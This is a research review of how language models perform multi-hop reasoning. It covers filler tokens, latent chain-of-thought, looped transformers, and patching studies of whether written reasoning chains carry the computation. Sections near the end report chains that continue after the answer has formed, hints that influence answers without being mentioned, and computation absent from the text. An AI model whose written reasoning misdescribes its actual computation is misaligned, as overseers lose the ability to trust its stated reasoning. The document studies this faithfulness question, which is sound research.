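Some models fail at two-hop reasoning even when the prompt states both facts, which should avoid these storage problems because attention can then read the facts at any layer. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the father of C" and asked about A's grandchild. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained nothing else, but picked at random between the two possible grandchildren when it also described a second family.

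Researchers trained a three-layer transformer on sequences that each contained five chains of linked facts. They reshuffled the names for every sequence, so the model had nothing to memorise. Over roughly the first 400 steps, it learned to guess among the five endpoints. It could rule out bridge entities because each appears twice, once as the end of one fact and once as the start of another, so the evidence for and against its being an endpoint cancelled out. After about 800 steps, the model's accuracy jumped to 100%.

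After the jump, each layer has one job:

1. The first layer attaches to every entity the name of the one before it in the same fact.
2. In the second, the question's entity finds the bridge, which now carries its name.
3. The third repeats the search with the bridge and finds the answer.

The model performs one reasoning hop per layer, in sequence. Earlier theoretical work described a method that needs fewer layers, but the model didn't learn it.

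Three layers can therefore be enough, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models have many more, so their failure must come from what they learned. The failure is not universal. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could combine facts in a prompt that listed eleven chains. Guo and colleagues tested models without instruction training and used different wording, which may explain the disagreement.

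Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found the same weakness in models trained from scratch on ordinary web text. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and each of the 64 training runs used 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Some models were transformers and others were linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory. The test prompt lists three people's birth years, then states that each of three other people was born in the same year as someone in the first group, and ends with a question about when one person in the second group was born.

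Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters clearly did better, at about 50%, and every other model was within five percentage points of guessing. If these transformers guessed whenever they failed to follow the link, they followed it in about a quarter of the questions. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the statements.

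The models could retrieve a fact stated in the prompt. When the prompt covered five people and directly stated the birth year in question, every model scored at least 99.1% without background text. Changing the wording or using other attributes, such as cities, didn't improve results on the two-hop version.

Allen-Zhu recommends including multi-hop examples early in pretraining, because the skill may be hard to add later. The evidence for this comes from other skills, such as correcting mistakes in mathematical solutions. For two-hop questions, Guo and colleagues report that very few steps of fine-tuning taught their models to ignore the distracting facts. Such brief training may teach little beyond one style of prompt, but the result suggests that the models lacked suitable examples more than capacity.

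### Why deployed models may do better

Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% in Greenblatt's test, where it had to recall both facts from its weights. That ought to be harder than reading them in seven short sentences. The obvious explanation is that commercial models are larger and are trained on far more text, though more text may not be enough at 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's models, and it still guessed when Guo and colleagues added a second family.

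Commercial models also receive further training on worked problems, whereas Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining. The questions differ too, because real facts come with associations that can point to the right answer, and randomly chosen names and birth years don't. Gemini's higher score could therefore reflect a better ability to follow links, easier questions, or both.

Deployed models have done badly when the prompt offers no such clues. In 2024, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare two entities. The prompt didn't state the entities' values, so the models had to find two other entities connecting them. Guessing gives 33.3%. With several thousand relevant facts in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo scored 33.3% without a written chain and 31.3% with one, while Gemini fell from 37.3% to 12.0%. Gemini's chains often led to the conclusion that the question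 had no definite answer, which counted as wrong. A small transformer that had grokked the same facts scored 99.3%. Both commercial models are now more than two years old, and the task requires a large search as well as several hops, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would handle Allen-Zhu's birth years.

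## Extra computation without words

A model that writes "John Lennon" before answering the Imagine question has the name in its text and also gets more computation from the extra forward passes. Pengmei and colleagues' comparison of models with and without a chain could not separate these two effects.

Three designs add computation without written steps. Filler tokens add positions to the prompt, feeding hidden states back into the model adds forward passes that produce no text, and looped layers run part of the network several times.

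### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens are meaningless text between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. The same filler follows every question, so it gives no information about the answer. Another version repeats the question instead.

The added positions work side by side, so they give the model more hidden states but no longer sequence of layers. For a model with L layers:

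| Addition | Extra hidden states | Longest sequence of layers before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| n filler tokens | n · L | L |
| n written tokens | n · L | (n + 1) · L |

When a model writes out an intermediate result, that token carries the result back to the first layer. A filler dot can't do this, even if the model writes it, because the dot is the same whatever the model has computed. Repeating the question has the same limit, but the model processes each word of the second copy with the whole question in context, whereas in the first copy it has only the words that came before.

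For a long time filler seemed useless. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, recount that a 2023 test on commercial models found no benefit, and that small transformers learned to use dots only after training on worked steps that can run in parallel. Newer models benefit without such training:

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hop questions | Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 34% |
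| A letter in the name of an unnamed city or element | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| | Qwen 3 480B | 43% | 47% |
| Sum of two recalled numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Chained equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

The Gemini figures are Greenblatt's, as reported by Brauer and colleagues. They show that his 34% for three-hop questions includes the help of 300 counting tokens, and his 60% for two-hop questions may also include filler. Greenblatt also found that repeating the problem improved mathematics answers given without written reasoning, while Brauer and colleagues tested only dots, numbers and letters.

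The letter questions are unusual two-hop questions. One asks for the last letter of Haryana's capital, so the model has to recall Chandigarh and then spell it. The equations require no recall because the prompt contains all the information needed to solve them.

Extra positions may not fully explain the gains. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic and four-digit multiplication. Counting to 100 as filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46% to 57% on arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on multiplication, but did not improve Qwen3-235B's on either task. The largest gain, from 62% to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is less reliable because the researchers could not insert filler into that model's replies themselves and so may have scored an unrepresentative set of answers.

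The kind of filler also mattered. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's multiplication score when the prompt had no worked examples but raised it when the prompt had ten, though the amount of added computation was about the same each time. In another multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler from attending to anything before it, so the model could not have used those positions to work on the question, yet the gain remained. They suggest that the filler may instead change how the model distributes its attention, or that the answer's position matters.

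In Brauer and colleagues' tasks, filler before the question did not help, although it added as many positions as filler after the question. This suggests that filler helps only when the model can process the question at those positions, but the distance between question and answer could also explain the result.

### Intermediate values across the dots

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer and position to find out what happens at the filler positions. One of their tasks is to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In DeepSeek V3 with ten dots, the first number was easiest to decode at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were still decodable but the sum was missing. Many failures therefore seem to happen after the model has recalled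 the facts, when it combines them.

The attention weights are consistent with this. At layer 40, the answer position normally gives about 16% of its attention to the question. With filler, it gives 3–4% to the question and 13–18% to the filler, which in turn attends to the question.

Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure that doesn't need the right values in advance:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers.
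2. Subtract each token's average probability over all questions, to remove tokens that always score high.
3. Add up the remaining scores across layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest tokens.
4. Give that list, without the question, to another language model and ask it what the first model was working on.

On letter questions that the models answered correctly, the unnamed city or element was among the top two word tokens in 67% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 62% for Kimi K2. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the rates rose to 93% and 90%. The figures without a judge are better evidence, because a judge can infer what the list doesn't contain. A control on the addition task replaced both true numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists with random ones. The judge still named both true numbers in 39% of cases, probably by recalling the atomic numbers of elements in the lists.

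To test whether the values matter, they paired questions that add the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 and another fact plus 93. They then copied the keys and values (which later positions read through attention) at the filler positions from one question's run into the other's. With 100 dots, the answer to the question they copied from typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and it became the model's output in 13% of pairs. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th place and became the output in 6%.

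A more precise test used the sum of two facts, with 50 dots. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often decodable had 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler, while copying the other 41 had little effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the numbers stored there. But the answer rarely switched completely, perhaps because the answer position could still read the original question directly. The reported transplants cover only addition and equations. For the letter questions, which are the only ones with a bridge entity, the evidence comes only from decoding.

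Filler also differs from a written chain in where the intermediate values appear. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 worked through these values at the answer position, with later values in higher layers. With 25 dots, the values followed the same order through the layers but were spread across the dots. In a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore seems to give an ordinary forward pass more positions to compute in, without adding sequential steps.

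If so, the gains count against the idea that silent answers fail only because the model runs out of layers. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers and the equations need only a few steps, yet adding dots nearly doubled its score. Extra positions could still ease a shortage of layers if they let the model recall the first fact at a lower layer, leaving more layers for the next step. Comparing the layer where Chandigarh first appears with and without dots would test this.

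### Hidden states fed back as inputs

Two training methods, Coconut and CODI, let a model take extra forward passes without choosing any token. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, describe the loop. The model's next input is its last hidden state, in place of the embedding of a sampled token:

written chain: input(t+1) = embedding(token sampled from h(t))

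latent chain: input(t+1) = h(t)

Here h(t) is the hidden state after the last layer at step t. Any information about Lennon in h(t) returns to the first layer, as in back-patching, but here the model has been trained to use it. A vector can also represent several candidate names at once, whereas a token commits the model to one.

CODI trains one network in two roles. As a teacher it writes out the steps, and as a student it takes a fixed number of latent steps before answering. The training loss has three parts:

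L = L(teacher's steps and answer) + L(student's answer) + ‖h(teacher) − h(student)‖₁

The last part makes the two hidden states similar just before the answer.

The researchers behind *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* trained a three-layer CODI model with six latent steps on a kind of two-hop arithmetic:

s₂ = x₁ · x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

s₃ = s₂ · x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

The model reads the three x values and has to output s₃, so s₂ plays the part of the bridge entity. They then took pairs of problems with the same x₃ but different bridges, and copied the hidden states at one position from one problem into the other. In a separate test, they allowed the answer position to read only one of the positions from the start marker to the end marker:

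| Position | Copying its state gives the other problem's answer | Accuracy when the answer can read only this position |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the latent steps | 90% | 5% |
| Latent step 1 | 80% | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 72% | 97% |
| Latent step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | 0% | 28% |
| Marker after the latent steps | 0% | 4% |

Steps 3 and 4 each also supported high accuracy on their own (94% and 80%). The answer position thus gets the bridge mainly from the first four latent steps, and it gets x₃ by a separate, nearly direct route from the input. The last two steps still hold some usable information about the bridge, but changing either one has little effect while the earlier copies remain, so the model could skip them on this task.

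At the start marker, a simple classifier could read the bridge entity after layer 2, before the model had fed anything back. The model therefore doesn't need the loop to find the bridge entity for two hops. The latent steps seem mainly to keep the entity where the answer position has learned to attend. Nobody has reported whether ordinary filler positions, trained the same way, would do this equally well.

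Longer chains show the limits of the method. With three hops, both intermediate values usually became decodable in order. From four hops on, the researchers could usually decode only the last one or two. Giving the model anywhere from 1 to 20 latent steps on 31-hop problems didn't reliably produce a longer sequence of intermediate values. They compared three small models of the same size on problems with up to 32 inputs:

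| Training | Numbers modulo 50 | Numbers modulo 41 |
|---|---|---|
| No intermediate steps | 26% | 5% |
| CODI | 44% | 9% |
| Written chain | 100% | 100% |

The researchers attribute the difference between the two columns to how much earlier information a model can discard. Modulo 50, multiplying either 1 or 6 by 10 gives 10, so later steps don't depend on which value came before. Such steps often make the early inputs irrelevant. Modulo 41, no multiplication in the task merges two values, because 41 is prime, so the model has to track the whole chain. CODI therefore does best when it can reduce the problem to its last few steps.

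CODI also learned from written steps during training, so the extra passes alone may not explain its lead over the model without steps. When the researchers removed the teacher's part of the loss, the intermediate values disappeared from the latent steps.

Li and colleagues studied larger models, up to 4 billion parameters, on school mathematics and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They set one of six latent steps to zero and counted how often the final answer changed. The rate was around 10% to 20% or higher for several models in mathematics, and mostly below 10% on the multiple-choice questions. The most influential steps were often in the middle, and stronger models depended less on any single step. The count includes changes from one wrong answer to another, so a high rate doesn't show that a step improves accuracy.

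They also stopped the model early and read out its answer. On the multiple-choice questions, the model needed only a few steps for nearly all the questions it ever got right. In mathematics, the number of solved problems often kept growing up to the sixth step. But they counted a question as solved if any step so far had given the right answer, so a lucky guess at an early step counted even if a later step gave a wrong answer.

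To test how the steps depend on each other, the researchers changed one step and measured how far the answer probabilities shifted at each later one. In written chains, a change mostly affected the next step. In latent chains, the strongest effects often skipped several steps, and in Coconut they often went straight from an early step to the last. Six latent steps are therefore not equivalent to six written ones. On yes-or-no questions, the model's output probabilities favoured one answer from early on, but a probe could still find support for both answers in the hidden states until the final step.

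### Looped layers

In a looped transformer, each pass through the repeated block starts from the result of the previous pass:

h(t+1) = F(h(t))

F is the block, which uses the same weights in every loop, and h(t) contains the hidden states at all positions after loop t. Looping adds no positions. If the first loop finds Lennon, the second can look up his spouse in the same weights, as with the shared weights in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*.

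Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, examined two looped models that Kohli and colleagues had released. Both repeat a block of four layers. One was trained on chains of up to 13 hops and the other on chains of up to 22. The prompt gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to recall every fact from its weights. Training scored only the final entity, so nothing taught the models to represent the intermediate entities.

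Linear classifiers nevertheless found the intermediate entities in the order of the chain for both 6-hop and 12-hop questions. The model trained with a fixed six loops reached 80% accuracy after four loops on 6-hop questions and after six on 12-hop questions. The other model, trained with a varying number of loops and on longer chains, needed only two loops for 6-hop questions and five for 12-hop questions.

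These models therefore complete more than one hop per loop. To do this, they must be able to look up facts at more than one layer of the block, so the block may still store some facts twice. But the number of copies doesn't have to grow with the length of the chain.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses the entities it represents. They worked with the six-loop model on 10-hop chains:

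1. After a given loop, find the last entity up to which the classifiers can confidently decode the whole chain.
2. Choose a second chain that has reached a different entity at the same point, with the same relations still to follow.
3. Copy only the part of the hidden state that distinguishes entities, at that one position.
4. Run the remaining loops and see which answer comes out.

When they did this after loops 2 to 5, the model gave the second chain's answer in 79% to 97% of cases. Random changes of the same size produced that answer 68 to 82 percentage points less often. Within one loop of the change, the next two entities usually switched to the second chain, while the fourth hardly changed. The new final answer almost never appeared before the fifth loop, even when the change came much earlier, so the copied state didn't simply contain the answer.

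In their last control, they copied the state from a chain that had reached the same entity through different relations, which is like replacing Imagine with another of Lennon's songs. The model kept its original answer in more than 99% of cases. Together, these tests show that the model continues from the entity, not from a memorised link between the start and end of the chain. They are the most complete evidence of hop-by-hop composition for any of the three designs, although the model is small and its vocabulary has only 217 tokens.

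More loops don't automatically leave time for another hop. In separate models trained on invented biographies, Massoli and colleagues measured how much a simple decoder could read of a single fact after each loop:

M(t) = H₀ − CE(t)

H₀ is the number of bits needed to pick out the right value by guessing, about 7.6 for one of 200 cities, and CE(t) is the decoder's remaining error in bits. Models with more facts to store took more loops to make them readable. An eight-loop model took nearly twice as many loops to recall a fact as a four-loop model, so the additional loops mostly made a single lookup take longer. When the researchers trained the model to give the answer after every loop, facts became almost fully readable after the first loop. Whether any loops are left for the second hop therefore depends on how the model is trained.

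The form of the bridge entity matters here too. Massoli and colleagues cite work by Fu and colleagues in which a looped model's bridge entity could be decoded but didn't match the kind of input the next loop takes. Shi found much the same problem after fine-tuning ordinary models.

### The property that helps

| Design | Extra positions | Extra serial depth | Discrete intermediate result | Human-readable text |
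|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filler tokens | Yes | No | No | No |
| Repeated question | Yes | No | No | Yes, but no intermediate result |
| Fed-back hidden states | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Looped layers | No | Yes | No | No |

The evidence best supports extra serial depth as what improves multi-hop reasoning, provided that the added layers can access the facts needed for the next hop. Looped models follow chains of 12 hops without extra positions or text. But depth alone isn't enough. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the ordinary model had as many layers as the one with shared weights and still failed on unpractised second facts. A written chain provides both the serial depth and access to the needed facts.

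Extra token positions also help some large models, but less consistently, and the gain may not always come from computation on the question. The computation doesn't seem to require readable text.

Whether discrete intermediate results help is harder to judge. The written chain's lead over CODI on long arithmetic problems may come from committing to one value at each step, which would keep errors from building up, or from having a step for every hop, when CODI had only six latent steps in total. To separate these explanations, researchers could give CODI one latent step per hop and compare feeding back the hidden state with feeding back the embedding of its most likely token.

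## Whether the written chain carries the computation

A simple way to test whether a model uses its written steps is to change one. Suppose a model answering the Imagine question has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon." A researcher replaces Lennon's name with Johnny Cash's and lets the model continue. If the model now names June Carter, Cash's wife, it has taken the bridge entity from the text. If it still names Yoko Ono, it has reached the answer some other way.

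### Changing the bridge in the text

The edit has to come before the model writes the second hop. If the chain already contains "His spouse is Yoko Ono", the model can copy the answer from there. The new name should also have the same number of tokens as the old one, so that the model does the same amount of computation in both runs.

Models sometimes write a wrong bridge on their own, which provides a version of this test without a deliberate edit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in nearly all its failures with a written chain on SOCRATES, as one would expect if the second hop starts from the written name. But a model that recalls the wrong bridge could make the same mistake without writing it down, so only a deliberate edit separates the effect of the text from the effect of the recall that produced it.

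*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) compares the intermediate values written in a chain to variables in a program, where every later line uses the variable's current value. Deliberate changes to these written values showed that they are causally related to the final output and can be altered much as a variable can. Removing the tokens that hold no results did not reduce performance. If the same is true of factual chains, the name "John Lennon" alone would help as much as the full sentence.

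Changing the numbers or operators in a chain may disrupt the reasoning process itself, as well as replace information. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* avoids such edits for this reason.

### Why a model may ignore the change

The question stays in the context while the model writes, so the model can attend to both "Imagine" and "Johnny Cash" when it answers. A model that has already computed "Ono" from the question may give that answer regardless of the written text. Or the model may correct Cash to Lennon, the actual performer of "Imagine", and answer from there. The output is the same in both cases, but in the second the model may not have computed the answer beforehand.

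Researchers can largely rule out that a model already had the answer before writing its chain by choosing questions it gets wrong without one. For example, GPT-4o rarely answered the SOCRATES year questions correctly without a chain. So if it kept its answer after researchers changed the year in its chain, it would probably be correcting the year.

An answer that follows the edit doesn't show that the model needed the text. It may have had the right answer and still gone by the name it had just read. A second test is therefore necessary, which is to remove the chain. The two tests together distinguish four cases:

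| Answer without the chain | Answer with an altered bridge | Role of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Follows the new bridge | Necessary |
| Right | Follows the new bridge | Used, though unnecessary |
| Right | Stays the same | Probably written after the model had settled on its answer |
| Wrong | Stays the same | Helps in some other way, such as by adding computation, or the model corrects the edit |

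### How later steps read earlier ones

When the model is about to name the spouse, attention heads at that position can look back at the written name. Each head compares a query vector q from the current position with a key vector k(j) from each available position j:

w(j) = softmax over j of (q · k(j) / √d)

output = Σ w(j) · v(j)

Here d is the dimension of the key vector, and v(j) holds the information that position j passes on. A head retrieves an earlier step when its weight w on that step's position is large.

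Several earlier studies looked for heads that do this kind of work. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described induction heads, which copy material from earlier in the context. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) identified iteration heads, which help a model generate a chain step by step. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) used patching to study written chains and measured how closely the output probabilities of a patched run matched those of a run with a chain.

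In a factual chain, an attention head can retrieve facts about a named person as well as the name. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the model can retrieve his spouse through the process Geva and colleagues described for recalling single facts. Blocking attention from all later positions to the written name would test whether the model does this. It should then fail if it needs the chain, but still answer correctly if it has already derived "Yoko Ono" from the question.

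### Patching a chain into a direct answer

The patching study of August 2026 asks whether head outputs from a run with a chain can change an answer that the model gives without one. The researchers used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and 32 problems from SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems. The model answered 66% correctly after a worked example with reasoning steps, and 31% after an example with only the answer. Both examples contained the phrase "The answer is", which let the researchers line up the two runs at the point where the answer begins. They then took four steps:

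1. Run the model with a chain and save the output of every attention head at every token of the chain.
2. Insert one saved output at a time into the run without a chain, just after "The answer is".
3. Group the results by the part of speech of the chain token, such as noun or number, and select the three most effective heads in each group.
4. Insert the selected outputs together in a single run.

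The last step was necessary because no single head moved the output far towards that of the run with a chain.

They used two measures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the next-token probabilities of two runs and goes from 0, for identical probabilities, to about 0.693. The margin recovery is

recovery = (M patched − M direct) / (M chain − M direct)

where M is the score of the right token minus the score of its strongest competitor. The averages were:

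| What the researchers inserted | Divergence from the run with a chain | Margin recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.387 | 0% |
| Outputs from the same question's chain | 0.242 | 18% |
| Outputs from another question's chain | 0.259 | 10% |

Inserting random activations did not reproduce these improvements, even though the researchers again chose the heads that happened to work best.

The other question's chain reduced divergence 88% as much as the same question's chain did. It normally contains neither the right numbers nor the right intermediate result, so most of that reduction can't come from passing on the result of a written step. The patch may instead make the model more likely to produce a number at that point, for example. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* interprets the transfer between questions as partly reusable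 support for reasoning. The same question's chain recovered nearly twice as much of the margin as the other question's chain did, which is better evidence that some of the content matters.

Both measures use only the first token of the answer. The model got one multiplication problem wrong with and without a chain, even though the target token already had a probability of 88% before the patch. In another problem, which the model solved only with a chain, patching lowered the target token's probability from 43% to 5%. The averages therefore don't show how many answers the patch would correct.

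The researchers also switched off the selected heads while the model wrote its chain. Accuracy fell from 66% to zero, while switching off heads at random left it at 38%. But when they switched off the heads that had responded best to random activations, the model solved only four of the 32 problems, and the difference between four and zero could be due to chance. Switching off the heads selected from real chains also reduced accuracy on bare sums such as "14 + 312 =" from 34% to 9%, so these heads are evidently not specific to written reasoning. Some failures occurred because the model left out the phrase "The answer is" or mixed in material from the worked example.

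The researchers therefore describe the chain as a useful control signal whose text may be only a partly faithful explanation. Their patches show that activations from the chain can influence the answer, but those activations could do so even if the words misdescribed the computation.

### From arithmetic to facts

An SVAMP problem states the numbers the model needs, but a two-hop question requires the model to recall both facts from its weights. Some of the 32 problems take only one operation, so they have no intermediate result that corresponds to a bridge entity.

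A model can need a written chain more for a factual question than for arithmetic, because writing the bridge makes facts available that the model stores only in its lower layers. It can also need the chain less, because it may have memorised a link from Imagine to Ono, while a word problem with new numbers offers fewer such links. We therefore can't use the arithmetic results to predict how often a factual answer depends on its chain. The ability to read an earlier result back through attention probably does transfer, since it doesn't depend on whether the result is a number or a name. The models that Pengmei and colleagues trained from scratch used a written bridge successfully, although they had learned to do so from examples.

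### Three hypotheses

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers often change three things at once when they compare answers with and without a chain: the visible text, the hidden states and the amount of computation. The paper sets out a hypothesis for each:

| Hypothesis | What mainly carries multi-step reasoning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | A sequence of hidden states that hold intermediate results | The model often settles on results before it writes them or without writing them, and changing its hidden states changes its reasoning even if the text is incomplete or missing |
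| H2 | The visible chain | Changing the chain has the strongest effect on the answer, and the model settles on results as it writes them |
| H0 | The amount of serial computation, in any form | Equal amounts of extra computation produce most of the same gains, so other procedures can often replace a meaningful chain |

Wang considers H1 the best default, but not for every task. H2 may fit better when the task forces the model to use explicit steps, such as when a separate program computes the answer from what the model has written. H0 may fit better when the gain comes from a longer search.

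According to Wang, a strong case for H2 would need experiments that change the meaning of a written step while keeping the amount of serial computation fixed. Replacing one bridge entity with another of the same length does this. If the answer follows the new bridge, H0 can't explain the change. The finding that a chain works equally well without its non-result tokens also counts against H0, since a shorter chain gives the model less computation. Results with filler tokens support H0 on some tasks, although these tokens add positions rather than serial depth.

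H1 and H2 are harder to separate than they appear in the table. In a transformer, the written word "Lennon" can affect the answer only through the hidden states it produces, so changing those states would change the answer even if the model depended entirely on its written chain. A successful intervention on hidden states supports H1 over H2 only if the text could not have supplied the same information. It would be easier to test the narrower question of whether the model needs the bridge in the text to get from the first hop to the second. The swaps inside Claude show that it doesn't always need it there, but they don't show what happens when Claude writes the bridge down.

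### How much of an effect passes through the text

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how far a chain passes on the influence of a hint. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a prompt such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". Then they combined questions and chains from the two runs:

direct effect = average of p(hinted question, plain chain) − p(plain question, plain chain)

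indirect effect = average of p(plain question, hinted chain) − p(plain question, plain chain)

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, and the "hinted chain" is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. To measure the indirect effect, the researchers remove the hint but keep the hinted chain, so the hint can influence the answer only through the chain. If the model had written the chain only to justify an answer it had already chosen, and then ignored the chain when answering, the indirect effect would be zero.

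The researchers analysed chains that did not appear to mention the hint. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three smaller models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and on all three question sets. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama 3 8B on two sets, and smaller for Gemma 3 4B on two. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint gave the answer in metadata, while the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the hinted answer.

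Neither H1 nor H2, in its strong form, fits all of these results. The indirect effect shows that the chain can change the answer, and the direct effect shows that information also reaches the answer without passing through the chain. H0 does not easily explain the indirect effect, because both runs include a chain and differ mainly in its content.

In Qwen 3 32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect. A chain written under that hint made the hinted answer less likely, so the chain may have countered the hint in this model. You would not expect this effect from a chain that merely rationalised the hinted answer.

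A positive indirect effect doesn't prove that the model uses the reasoning steps. A chain may include "so the answer is B", and the model can then choose B without using the steps before it. Cutting every chain just before an answer first appears would rule out this explanation.

The classification of the chains is also unreliable. A language model judged whether each chain mentioned the hint, and it agreed with human labels in 80% of cases. But only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and it identified only 31% of the chains that did. Some of the chains it marked as not mentioning the hint may therefore have stated the professor's opinion explicitly.

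Zaman and Srivastava ran two further tests. In the first, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for the smaller models and 72% for the larger ones. Where the answer stayed the same, the chain was not necessary for it. The results of both tests held when they kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

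In the second test, researchers trained a model to forget one written step and checked whether its answer without a chain changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. In those cases, the answer without a chain must have depended on something that the chain also mentioned. A chain can therefore correctly describe part of the model's reasoning even if the model doesn't use the chain to reach its answer.

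### Text that continues after the answer

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to determine when a model settles on its answer. The researchers tested nine open models on seven sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and planning. At the end of every written step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the right answer, and counted the model as settled if that probability was above 0.3. They also checked whether the chain had stated the answer by then. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

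H1 predicts such disagreements. Detectors found 168,302 mismatches, and 58.0% were what the researchers call confabulated steps, where the probability barely changes while the model keeps writing. Replacing the text of these steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. This is good evidence that some of the text is unnecessary.

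The researchers also cut chains short. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut at a confabulated step than at a random one. This also suggests that the model didn't need the confabulated steps.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on what they call hidden reasoning, steps where the probability of the answer jumps although the text shows no matching progress. Cutting the chain at these steps unexpectedly gave higher accuracy than cutting it at random. Accuracy should have been lower if the model still needed the hidden computation afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest that many of the jumps mark the point where the answer has finished forming. If they are right, the jumps are still evidence that answers form before the text states them, but not that the model then does further necessary work that the text doesn't show.

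Position in the chain could explain part of both results. A random cut may come before the chain has supplied the information the model needs, while the detected steps may come later. This objection applies less to the replacement test, which leaves the rest of the chain in place and includes neighbouring steps as a comparison.

The 58% figure is not the share of text that models write after silently finding the answer, because a mismatch with a stable probability can also occur when the chain has stated the answer but the lens doesn't show it. Also, 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without premature convergence (the answer being readable at least two steps before the chain states it). The readout may also depend on the format of the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, agreement was 19% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 90% for the 32-billion-parameter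 one.

To test whether the readout affects the output, Li and colleagues removed the direction corresponding to the answer token from the hidden states. At the strongest of several settings, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases. This shows that the model uses the direction at some point before it answers, but not that the answer was already fixed when the lens first detected it.

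A model that settles on an answer early may still have needed the first part of its chain. Across 35 combinations of model and problem set, written chains helped more where the agreement was lower (a correlation of −0.42). The correlation was weaker and no longer significant when calculated from ranks, and it depended heavily on ProsQA, a set of planning problems. On those problems, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was 98.3% accurate, with an agreement of only 33%. The first steps probably supply what the model needs and the rest are redundant, because the chains could not have helped if models had known the answers before writing anything.

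### Which chains two-hop questions need

A typical two-hop chain contains a single intermediate result, so it has little room for redundant text between the bridge and the answer. The findings about long chains are therefore weak evidence about whether a model needs to write a bridge such as "John Lennon".

For most SOCRATES year questions, GPT-4o does need something that the chain provides, since it does well on them only when it can write one. To find out whether it needs the written year or only the extra computation, researchers could replace the year in the chain with an equally long string of dots, or with a different year. H2 predicts that the dots would remove most of the benefit and that a new year would lead to that year's prizewinner. H0 predicts that the model would do almost as well with the dots. (A looped model might not need the text at all, so a chain that is necessary for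 GPT-4o need not be necessary for every model.)

GPT-4o can answer most country questions without the chain, but it may still use the chain when it has one. Suppose it has written that a university is in Cambodia, and a researcher changes the country to Laos. If the model then gives the Lao anthem, it has used the written country. If it still gives the Cambodian anthem, "Nokor Reach", it may have computed that answer before it wrote anything, or it may have detected the error. Asking it afterwards which country the university is in would not distinguish these two explanations, because it could recall Cambodia in either case. Tracking both countries and both anthems in the hidden states between the edit and the answer could distinguish them, but only in an open model.
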